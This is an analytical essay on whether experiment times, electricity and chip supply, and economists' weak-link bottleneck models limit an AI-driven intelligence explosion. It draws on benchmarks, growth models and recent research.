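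Much therefore depends on how far clever methods can shorten the wait. Engineers already speed up tests of how materials age by heating them. Many chemical reactions go about twice as fast for every 10 degrees Celsius rise in temperature, so a plastic kept at 65 degrees ages about sixteen times as fast as one kept at 25. Ten years of ageing then take seven to eight months. This works only if heat speeds up the same reactions that would have happened anyway, and it fails if the plastic melts.

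Medical researchers can take a similar shortcut by measuring an early sign of success instead of the final result. The amount of HIV in patients' blood shows within weeks whether a drug is working, while comparing death rates would take years. But early signs can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming that this would save lives. A large trial then found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Researchers learned which signs to trust by running long trials, so an AI could use this method safely only where such trials had already been done.

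Goertzel and Loosemore's argument also depends on slow experiments more than they seem to notice. They say that if AI software is too complex to improve, the AI could build faster hardware instead, which they think is probably the quickest route anyway. But they say elsewhere that faster hardware would require a hardware laboratory and new physical experiments, some of them slow. An AI that improved its software would avoid that problem.

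### Parallel experiments and learned simulators

Running many experiments at once also saves time, and it helps more than the comparison with pregnancy suggests. The statistical power of a stroke trial depends mostly on the number of strokes. If 2 per cent of patients have a stroke each year, 1,000 patients will have about 100 strokes in five years, and 10,000 will have as many in six months. The covid vaccine trials worked like this. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 40,000 people in 2020 and had a clear result, based on 170 cases, in under four months.

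Enrolling more patients in a trial can't reveal a side effect any sooner if it takes four years to appear. Running more experiments at once also does little to speed up research in which each experiment depends on the last. With enough equipment, a team can test 10,000 candidate materials in a month. But if it needs ten such rounds, and chooses the candidates for each round after seeing the previous results, the work will still take ten months.

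Robots make it easier to run experiments in parallel and at night. *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) reports on a visit to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, where AI-controlled robots have replaced laboratory benches. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes round-the-clock laboratories that work on everything from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. A laboratory that runs 168 hours a week instead of 40 gets about four times as much use out of its machines. That is a large gain for a research budget, but it is far from an explosion, and longer hours do not speed up the growth of cells that divide once a day.

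Simulation saves more time if an AI can learn to predict the outcome without calculating every step. The standard example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence in minutes or hours, where laboratories often needed months or years. In his 2017 reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky asked whether an AI couldn't "crack the protein folding problem and deploy arbitrary biological systems". Three years later, AlphaFold largely solved the folding problem, at least for the shapes of single proteins. Nobody has yet deployed arbitrary biological systems, which requires knowing how thousands of proteins behave together in a living cell.

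AlphaFold supports Verdon's second premise and weakens his fourth. It needed samples from nature, and learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over roughly half a century. But it could then predict the shapes of some 200 million other proteins with very little computation. To do this, it did not have to simulate folding step by step, which takes as much computation as Verdon says.

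Whether AI can repeat this success depends on the data. Laboratories had deposited their protein structures in a single public archive, in a standard format, and each structure was a fairly clear example of what AlphaFold had to learn to predict. No comparable archive records how hundreds of thousands of different drugs affect people over five years. An AI could learn to simulate a stroke trial only from such records, and most of them would have to come from new trials.

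### Mathematics and the laboratory in 2026

If experiments hold research back, AI should advance fastest in fields that don't need them. Mathematics is the clearest case, because an AI can write a proof and have a program such as Lean check every step without waiting for an experiment.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results in mathematics and related fields. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that they included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the usual one is impractical. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Another result broke a speed barrier for multiplying large numbers that had stood since the 1960s.

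According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models six weeks later to prove a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof used 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Within days, OpenAI had also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected a proof that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the central open problem of his field.

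People have become the slow part of this process. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that almost all of the proofs had apparently not yet been understood by any human. Moshkovitz called the central construction in one of them "alien craziness". But a formal proof can be checked before anyone understands it, while laboratories have no way to check a claim about cells as easily.

Progress in laboratory science looks much slower. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether AI agents can decide which experiment to run next, using 20 tasks built from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent saw what the scientists had known at the time and chose the next step, which the researchers graded against 20 to 22 criteria based on the laboratory's actual decision. The best agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, met about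 41 per cent of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

The comparison is suggestive but rough, because twenty tasks are not many and an agent could lose marks for a good idea that the laboratory hadn't thought of. More importantly, a low score shows poor judgement, which isn't the kind of limit Verdon describes. When Reilly and colleagues gave the agents a one-sentence hint, the agents turned out to have the relevant knowledge. Better models may soon close much of this gap, as they did in mathematics.

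The time the agents took is better evidence for Verdon. Astra needed a median of five minutes per task. If the experiment it chooses lasts a week, the decision takes up one two-thousandth of the cycle, and thinking a thousand times faster would save almost no time. Better judgement could still save a lot, because intelligence speeds up laboratory work mainly by reducing the number of experiments needed, and only sometimes by shortening them. If a good scientist needs twenty such experiments to reach an answer and an AI needs only four, the AI finishes in four weeks instead of twenty.

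### Where AI research belongs

Fields of research differ enormously in how long they have to wait for a result:

| Field | How researchers test an idea | Typical wait for one result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Run a proof checker | Seconds to hours |
| AI software | Train a model and measure its performance | Minutes for a tiny model, months for a leading one |
| Cell biology | Grow and treat cells | Days to weeks |
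| Batteries and materials | Make a sample and wear it out | Hours to years |
| Drugs | Give them to patients | Months to years |

Verdon's argument is strong for the last three rows and for nanotechnology. It gives good reason to doubt that an AI could release working nanobots within days of reaching human level. The doubt is weaker over several years, because by then the AI could have run many experiments, trained better simulators on the results and found faster methods.

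The argument hardly applies to AI software. An AI can test a new training method on a computer, using mostly existing data, without having to grow a cell or wait for a battery to fail. These experiments still require computing power, and large ones take months, so they could become a bottleneck too. That bottleneck would come from a shortage of chips and training time, and would have little to do with collecting samples from nature. Chip research falls in between, because engineers can simulate a new circuit but have to manufacture a new kind of transistor to find out how it behaves.

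A software intelligence explosion could therefore happen while the AI's knowledge of cells and materials grew much more slowly. The AI might be far better than people at mathematics, programming and designing other AI systems, and still have to wait five years to observe a drug's five-year effects.

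## Electricity and chips

Research on AI software needs processors and the electricity to run them, even though it needs no cells or patients. In his mid-2026 interview on Manifold, Verdon argued that people can build only so many nuclear reactors to power processors. He therefore expects present AI to stay in a "local optimum", and perhaps to follow an S-curve, until new hardware arrives.

A local optimum is like the top of a small hill beside a higher one, where every short step leads down. Chip makers, programmers and AI companies have spent years adapting to one another's products, so a fundamentally better kind of computer might at first perform worse than the existing kind. An S-curve starts slowly, rises steeply and then levels off. In steps, Verdon's argument runs roughly like this:

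1. AI on present processors uses a great deal of electricity for what it achieves.
2. The electricity supply grows slowly because power stations take years to build.
3. So the computing power available to AI will soon grow only slowly.
4. AI improves only as fast as the computing power available to it.
5. So present AI will level off until someone builds more efficient hardware.

Verdon supported the first step by comparing a 20-watt brain with a megawatt cluster running Mythos. A large reactor produces about a gigawatt, enough to power a thousand such clusters or fifty million brains. His chip company, Extropic, stands to gain if people accept the argument, but the bottleneck is real and the supply figures support part of his argument.

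### How fast the supply is growing

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). That was less than 2 per cent of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency expects their use to reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026).

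A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so meeting the increase with reactors alone would take about 65 new ones by 2030, and nobody will build that many. But data centres can also run on gas, wind and solar power, and a solar farm takes much less time to build than a reactor.

The obstacles the agency lists are delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging (the step in which a factory joins a processor to its memory in a single unit). These obstacles have little to do with reactors. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support, and developers will not complete all of them.

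Despite these shortages, chip supply has grown faster than electricity supply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's findings, reports in figures from November 2026 that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, though demand for AI chips still outstrips supply. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, on an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the computing power it shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

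Electricity could slow this growth. If AI facilities used 100 terawatt-hours in 2025, the agency's projection implies that they would use nearly five times as much in 2030. If chips also became twice as efficient every two years, AI's computing power would grow about 27-fold over the five years, compared with almost 120-fold at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year. Verdon may well be right that electricity will hold back hardware in the next few years, but on these assumptions computing power would still nearly double every year rather than level off.

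### More systems or better ones

Electricity limits how many AI systems can run at once, while Verdon's conclusion is about how good they can become. A laboratory limited to 100 megawatts can run a hundred of Verdon's megawatt clusters. If its researchers find a better way to train the model, they can install the improved version on all hundred clusters without using more power. If they find a way to run the same model with half the computation, the laboratory can run the equivalent of two hundred clusters.

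The power that one system needs also varies enormously. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. If they shared all the electricity that data centres used in 2025, each would have about 28 watts, not much more than a human brain uses. Cheap models can't do everything Mythos can, so this doesn't refute Verdon's guess of a megawatt. But a forecast based on that guess would be badly wrong if cheap models could later do the same work.

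Once AI systems carry out AI research, a laboratory with more electricity can run more of these systems and so improve AI faster. The size of this effect depends on what the systems are trying to improve.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI:

| Loop | What AI improves | Whose work AI takes over | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
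| Software | Algorithms, training data and ways of using a trained model | Researchers at AI laboratories | About three months to train a leading model, less to refine an existing one |
| Chip technology | The performance of each chip | Researchers at companies that design chips, make them or build the machines for making them | Many months to bring new technology into factories and produce a stock of chips |
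| Chip production | The number of chips | Everyone who mines the materials and builds and runs the factories | Years to build a factory |

A shortage of factories slows both hardware loops. A shortage of electricity mainly slows chip production, since every additional chip needs power. It has less effect on chip technology, because a data centre that replaces its chips with ones twice as efficient gets twice the computing power from the same grid connection.

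The software loop doesn't need new factories or power stations, because its researchers can use chips that companies have already installed and connected. They still need computing power for experiments, but Verdon's argument about reactors doesn't show that they would run short of it.

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because the work takes place entirely on computers and AI laboratories can use records of their own staff doing it as training data. Chip research is harder to automate because specialists outside the AI laboratories pass much of the knowledge to one another, and because engineers have to test new designs in the physical world. Chip production also requires advanced robots, and progress in robotics has been relatively slow.

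A shortage of power and factories would delay the loops most likely to produce accelerating progress. Forethought gives even odds of acceleration if AI improves only software, about 75 per cent if it also improves chip technology, and about 90 per cent with all three loops. One reason is that robots able to build everything needed for more robots and chips could double production by doubling their own numbers. If software alone isn't enough, Forethought considers it fairly plausible that progress would start at about the pace of the early 2020s and later speed up until capabilities doubled every few months or faster. In that case, a power shortage would delay the explosion but not prevent it.

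Another of Forethought's scenarios is closer to Verdon's S-curve. Software improves rapidly on its own, then slows down, and further progress has to wait for hardware. Even in this scenario, AI would gain the equivalent of about a thousand times more computing power before the slowdown.

The new hardware Verdon hopes for could be part of the chip technology loop. If AI systems helped design chips with the 10,000-fold efficiency gain he has talked about, those chips could run more and better AI systems, which could work on the next design. The local optimum he describes would then delay an intelligence explosion for an uncertain time.

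### Why more chips need not mean an explosion

Exponential growth in the stock of chips gives little reason to think that a software intelligence explosion is more likely than it would be if the stock were fixed.

If hardware grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency grows sixfold, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 15.6-fold a year. If hardware grew fivefold instead, effective compute would grow 30-fold a year. That is faster but still exponential, because the product of two exponentials is also exponential. Growth becomes faster than exponential only if the growth rate of hardware or software keeps rising. For hardware, that would take one of the chip loops.

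An obvious objection is that more chips also allow more experiments and more AI researchers, which should improve the software faster. The economists' model of research can include this effect. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that r, the measure of returns to research, is below 1. Software then settles into a pattern in which it doubles r/(1 − r) times for every doubling of hardware:

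| r | Software progress on fixed hardware | Software progress if hardware grows 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Slows down over time | Settles at 2.6-fold a year |
| 0.8 | Slows down over time | Settles at about 46-fold a year |
| 1.2 | Faster than exponential | Faster than exponential |

More chips raise the speed in every row, but they don't change whether the software is above or below the threshold of r = 1. If r is exactly 1, however, growing hardware makes progress faster than exponential. When r is below 1, progress may speed up for a while before it reaches its steady rate. That rate can be very high, as the 46-fold figure shows, so people might have little time to react even without an explosion in the strict sense.

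Verdon is right if r is below 1, because progress would then keep slowing after the supply of chips halted. Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Since that range includes values on both sides of 1, nobody can say with confidence whether r is below 1, and the number of reactors won't settle the question.

### How much of the progress comes from software

Verdon's fourth step, that AI improves only as fast as its computing power, has not been true so far. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms let developers train a model of a given capability with about a sixth of the computing power needed a year earlier.

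To compare models that had taken different tests, they put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the model's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Two models can then be compared even if they have never taken the same test, as long as other models link their tests together. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's abilities, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not really true. Claude models, for instance, did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images.

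Software efficiency, growing sixfold a year, doubles about every four and a half months. Combined with the recent growth in hardware, effective compute doubles about every three months. If the supply of chips stopped growing and software kept its pace, the doubling time would lengthen by only about six weeks. Assuming that software would keep its pace is optimistic, because researchers achieved the sixfold gains while their own computing power was also increasing.

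Some of those gains may also depend on ever larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help much more in large runs than in small ones. In his invented example, a method improves efficiency by 10 per cent in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in a run of 10^25. If training runs stopped growing, researchers would lose the part of the improvement that comes from applying old ideas at a larger scale. Davidson accepts that this counts against a software intelligence explosion, but he thinks the effect is small because AI companies probably measure their progress over a few months at a time, during which scale changes little. He is guessing at how they measure it and asks them to publish the data.

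Prices have fallen even faster than Ho and colleagues' estimate would suggest. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

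They also report that the price of AI fell six times as fast as the price of computing. At steady rates of decline, this means computing became about 1.5 times cheaper each year, and other factors account for the remaining eight- or ninefold annual drop. Better software probably explains much of that drop, but thinner profit margins might too, and one reader asked how far investors were subsidising the prices. The decline also slows with time, from about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to about fivefold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

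Falling prices weaken Verdon's argument because he treats the amount of AI that a reactor can support as fairly stable. Even if the energy needed for a task fell much more slowly than its price, by a factor of 3.6 a year, a reactor could support 13 times as much of the same work after two years. But the trend doesn't prove that an explosion is coming, because it only describes how quickly companies make existing abilities cheaper, which they could keep doing for years without creating new ones.

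The best evidence on new abilities is the progress of the leading models, which did not level off as supply tightened. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its combined index of benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the two before. The acceleration came in April 2024, and roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. This suggests that a change of method can speed up progress on the same general kind of hardware. Progress could still follow an S-curve, since the steep middle of one looks much like the start of an explosion.

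### What each side can take from Kaplan

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates of training compute had typically been too high. But he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

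A training run of that size needs a modest amount of electricity. On early-2025 chips, the arithmetic takes about 2.8 gigawatt-hours, which a large reactor generates in under three hours. Real training uses more, because chips need cooling and spend time waiting for data. Even twenty times as much would take one reactor less than three days to generate. Companies need far more power to serve customers and run experiments, but a shortage of reactors would not prevent them from training another model like these.

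Kaplan's data also include cases in which capability rose without any improvement in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The later gains came from reinforcement learning, which also uses computing power, but they didn't require a larger or better pretrained model.

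Safety advocates can infer from this that a hardware shortage is weak protection against a software intelligence explosion, because better algorithms have already done more than extra hardware to advance AI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew a similar conclusion the same day. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he expects progress may continue to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

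Accelerationists can cite Kaplan's remark about research to argue that a shortage of chips and electricity could also slow software progress indirectly, if laboratories need large amounts of computing power to discover better algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* goes further and calls the growth of computing power "the key to AI progress", while accepting that algorithms and data also matter. Anthropic makes its forecast conditional in *When AI builds itself*, writing that current trends point to an AI able to develop its own successor "given enough compute".

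The disclosure is also awkward for safety advocates who want to control AI by controlling hardware. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on LessWrong the next day, called it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be able to train dangerous models. A commenter replied that Kaplan's figure covers only most of the year's models, so the strongest may have needed considerably more.

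Some of these advocates rely on much the same premise as Verdon. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes slowing AI down by restricting the computing power that companies use to improve it, which would work only if a lack of computing power holds back progress. The proposal fits Kaplan's account better than a limit on the size of single training runs does, because it also covers a company's experiments. McCandlish thinks a regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations per model could miss some capable systems, and Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10^25.

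## Weak links: what economists mean by a bottleneck

How much a shortage of chips or electricity slows AI depends on how easily other inputs can replace them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, and they have sixty years of theory about economies in which some things improve much faster than others. In most of their forecasts for AI, growth speeds up only gradually, but the same models can also produce explosive growth.

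### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol pointed out that industries with fast-rising productivity tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that hardly improve take up a growing share. A string quartet, the usual example, still needs four players for as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods, an effect economists call the cost disease.

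In a hypothetical town, 100 workers produce only food and child care, which residents always want in the same proportions. At first 80 people farm and 20 look after children. Farmers then become twice as productive every 25 years, while each carer can look after no more children than before.

| Farm productivity | Output of food and care | Rise since the row above | Workers in child care |
|---|---|---|---|
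| 1 | 100 | | 20% |
| 2 | 167 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 250 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 333 | 33% | 67% |
| 16 | 400 | 20% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 500 | | 100% |

Farming improves as fast as ever, but growth slows because more and more of the town's work is caring, which doesn't improve. Output can't pass 500, since by then everybody would be a carer. If carers also got better by 0.5 per cent a year, the ceiling would disappear, and growth would eventually settle at that rate.

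### How easily one input replaces another

The townspeople refuse to accept more food in place of child care. Most real choices are less rigid, and economists measure how rigid they are with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 10 per cent cheaper compared with machines, and firms respond by using about 5 per cent more labour per machine, σ is about 0.5. A standard formula for output is

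Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is output, K is capital (such as machines and buildings), L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. The exponent ρ is another way of expressing σ.

Suppose that σ is 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1, and that a is also 0.5. The formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

With one unit of each input, output is 1. If AI adds labour while capital stays at 1, output rises to 1.33 with two units of labour, 1.82 with ten and 1.98 with a hundred. However much labour AI adds, output can't more than double, because 0.5/L shrinks towards zero but 0.5/K stays at 0.5.

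The result depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Highest possible output with K = 1 and unlimited L |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 512 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

An elasticity below 1 therefore puts a ceiling on output, but the ceiling may be high. Most people would call a 512-fold rise in output an explosion. The ceiling also rises with the scarce input. When σ is 0.5, the highest possible output is twice K, so if capital grows by 3 per cent a year, output can keep growing at that rate.

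### When the models produce a singularity

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whose 1995 model of research came up earlier, applied Baumol's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, first circulated in 2017. They argue that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Economists call such a task a weak link.

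In their model, the economy relies on many tasks. Every task is essential, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1. People do each task until engineers find a way to automate it. In one simulation, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so the automated share approaches 100 per cent without reaching it.

In the simulation, growth settles at a constant rate rather than running away. The owners of machines end up with only about a third of all income, because whatever machines make becomes so cheap that people spend little on it. Workers still earn the other two thirds, from a shrinking set of essential tasks.

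Research also consists of tasks, such as searching the literature and running calculations and experiments. If new ideas get harder to find and AI takes over some of these tasks only once, research gets a boost but the economy's long-run growth rate doesn't change. If AI takes over a fixed fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, long-run growth is higher but still exponential.

Aghion and his co-authors also work out what it would take for growth to explode:

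- **Machines do every task in making goods.** As long as technology keeps improving, the growth rate itself rises without limit, although output stays finite on every date.
- **Machines do every task in research.** Income then becomes infinite at a definite date, provided that earlier ideas help at least slightly in finding new ones.
- **Tasks can replace one another more easily.** If σ is exactly 1, partial automation can be enough. In one example, machines do half the tasks in making goods and half in research, and a singularity still follows if new ideas raise output strongly enough. If σ is above 1, growth can explode without any further automation, because machines can make up for a shortage of people.
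- **An AI improves its own intelligence explosively, and this speeds up progress in physical work.** If physical tasks are essential and the AI can't make them much more productive, its intelligence explodes but output hardly changes.

The last case is the closest to Good's argument. Aghion and colleagues modeled an intelligence explosion, then asked what else would have to be true for the rest of the economy to follow.

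### Almost all tasks, and all of them

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while nothing else changed. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the answer as

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of total costs that those tasks account for today. For two values of σ, the formula gives:

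| Share of costs that machines take over (s) | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly, all software) | up 0.9% | up 2% |
| 33% (half of all labour) | up 19% | up 50% |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

Free and perfect software would make Americans about 1 or 2 per cent richer. Even automating 99 per cent of tasks would bring only a finite, one-time gain. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti suggest that the last few per cent of tasks might include running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring an old building and helping a confused dementia patient through the night.

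Full automation is different in kind because machines can then produce more machines without human labour. Suppose a fully automated economy has machines worth 100, which produce output worth 40 a year. It reinvests a fifth of that output, or 8, and loses 5 to wear and tear, so its stock of machines grows by 3 per cent a year. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, the stock grows by 11 per cent a year, and after another doubling by 27 per cent. If some tasks still needed people, there would soon be too few workers to use the extra machines fully.

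### How slow the acceleration could be

Jones and Tonetti used American data to estimate how fast this might happen. Official statistics cover productivity, wages and profits since 1950, but nobody had recorded which tasks machines took over and when. So they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least 100 essential tasks for each of several industries and judge how far firms had automated each task by each decade. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023.

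They conclude that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, and at least 9.5 points faster in the computer industry. They also calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, at least 87 per cent of later productivity growth would have been lost, because most growth came from putting machines to work on more tasks.

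The ChatGPT estimates are weak evidence. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti admitted this in their January draft, calling the figures the key "weak link" in their results.

Jones and Tonetti took σ from earlier studies, using 0.5 in January and 0.3 in a revised draft in March. Recent studies of how easily capital replaces labour give values between about 0.4 and 0.7, and the preferred estimate from an analysis that pooled many studies is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits for σ between tasks, because firms can also replace labour by automating new tasks. They also point out that the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent recently, even though the number of transistors on a chip has risen about 50-million-fold since the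 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown.

The two drafts simulate income per person, compared with what it would be if growth simply continued at its initial rate:

| Draft | σ | What the simulation assumes | Income in 2040 | Income in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0.5 | Automation continues as in the past | 4% higher | 19% higher |
| March 2026 | 0.3 | Automation continues as in the past | 3% higher | 13% higher |
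| March 2026 | 0.3 | The whole economy improves like the computer industry | 2.4 times as high | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

If past trends continue, growth in the March draft reaches only about 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. Until then, growth is almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3 per cent of them to people, so an economy heading for an explosion would be hard to tell from one that will stall.

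In the fast scenario, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, which would double the economy about every seven years. That is fast by ordinary standards, though slow to people who expect an explosion within months. In slides from May 2026, Jones updated the scenario, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", to reach 13 per cent growth by 2040.

Whether growth ever explodes in the model depends mainly on a number called Φ. For the case in which human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear, Jones and Tonetti approximate it as

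Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ)) / g

Here h is how fast people improve at their tasks (0.5 per cent a year), x is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth of total output (3 per cent). If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. With x at 1.7 per cent, the rate for private business, Φ is just under 1. With x at 4 per cent, as in the computer industry, Φ is about 2. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 would also push Φ for private business above 1, to about 1.3, and nobody knows σ precisely enough to rule out 0.5.

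Even a Φ well above 1 doesn't guarantee fast growth. The January draft had a Φ of 1.4, which makes growth hyperbolic. But growth starts at 1.4 per cent a year, and by the draft's rough calculation the formula takes 178 years to reach infinity.

### Jones on the next few decades

Jones (2026) sets out the case for a wider audience in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and electric light, engines, antibiotics and the internet did not change that long-run rate. Jones notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

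Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the journal's managing editor, highlights one of the essay's illustrations. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which Jones takes to be half of all inputs, output would rise by 19 per cent. The formula for infinitely productive machines gives this figure when σ is 0.2. If σ were 0.5, output would double, so the modest forecast depends heavily on the choice of σ.

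Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He thinks it is "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth. In his slides, he sums up the long run as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!"

He also uses radiologists as an example of how weak links affect wages. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) derives the same effect in a model of a job made up of essential tasks. When machines take over some of the tasks, the rest become more valuable, and workers' income can rise.

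### What if AI is not like earlier machines?

Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, praises Jones and Tonetti's account of the past but doubts that it will change many optimists' minds about the future. He notes that their model's building blocks would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago, and he lists five assumptions that AI might overturn.

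First, he says that ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. Jones gives a reason to agree in his slides, where he notes that weak links are scarce and so earn high returns. A firm that automated the last human task in an industry could make a fortune. But the prospect of profit doesn't guarantee success. For example, people have wanted cheaper child care for a long time and still don't have it.

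Coey's second complaint is that the model doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI in the model can't improve itself faster than the rest of the economy improves. This is true of Jones and Tonetti's model. The older paper by Aghion and his co-authors does separate them, and the outcome in its model depends on how much a superintelligence could speed up physical work.

Third, he argues that past data may be a poor guide to how research will work. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas get harder to find at the rate earlier economists measured, but AI may help scientists search more widely and combine old results better. In the January draft, a one-time rise of 25 per cent in research productivity puts income in 2040 about 22 per cent above trend instead of 4 per cent.

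Fourth, Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number could grow through investment. In one sense the model already has them, because machines can fully replace people in any task that firms have automated. A perfect digital employee would therefore change how quickly machines take over tasks, but not σ, which describes how well one task makes up for another. The March draft, published about two weeks after Coey wrote, includes a fast scenario in which machines take over tasks more quickly.

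Finally, Coey questions the assumption that either a person or a machine does each task. If they often work together, better AI could also make people more productive at the tasks that hold everything else back. A nurse with an AI assistant might look after more patients. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them, and he doesn't calculate how they would affect growth.

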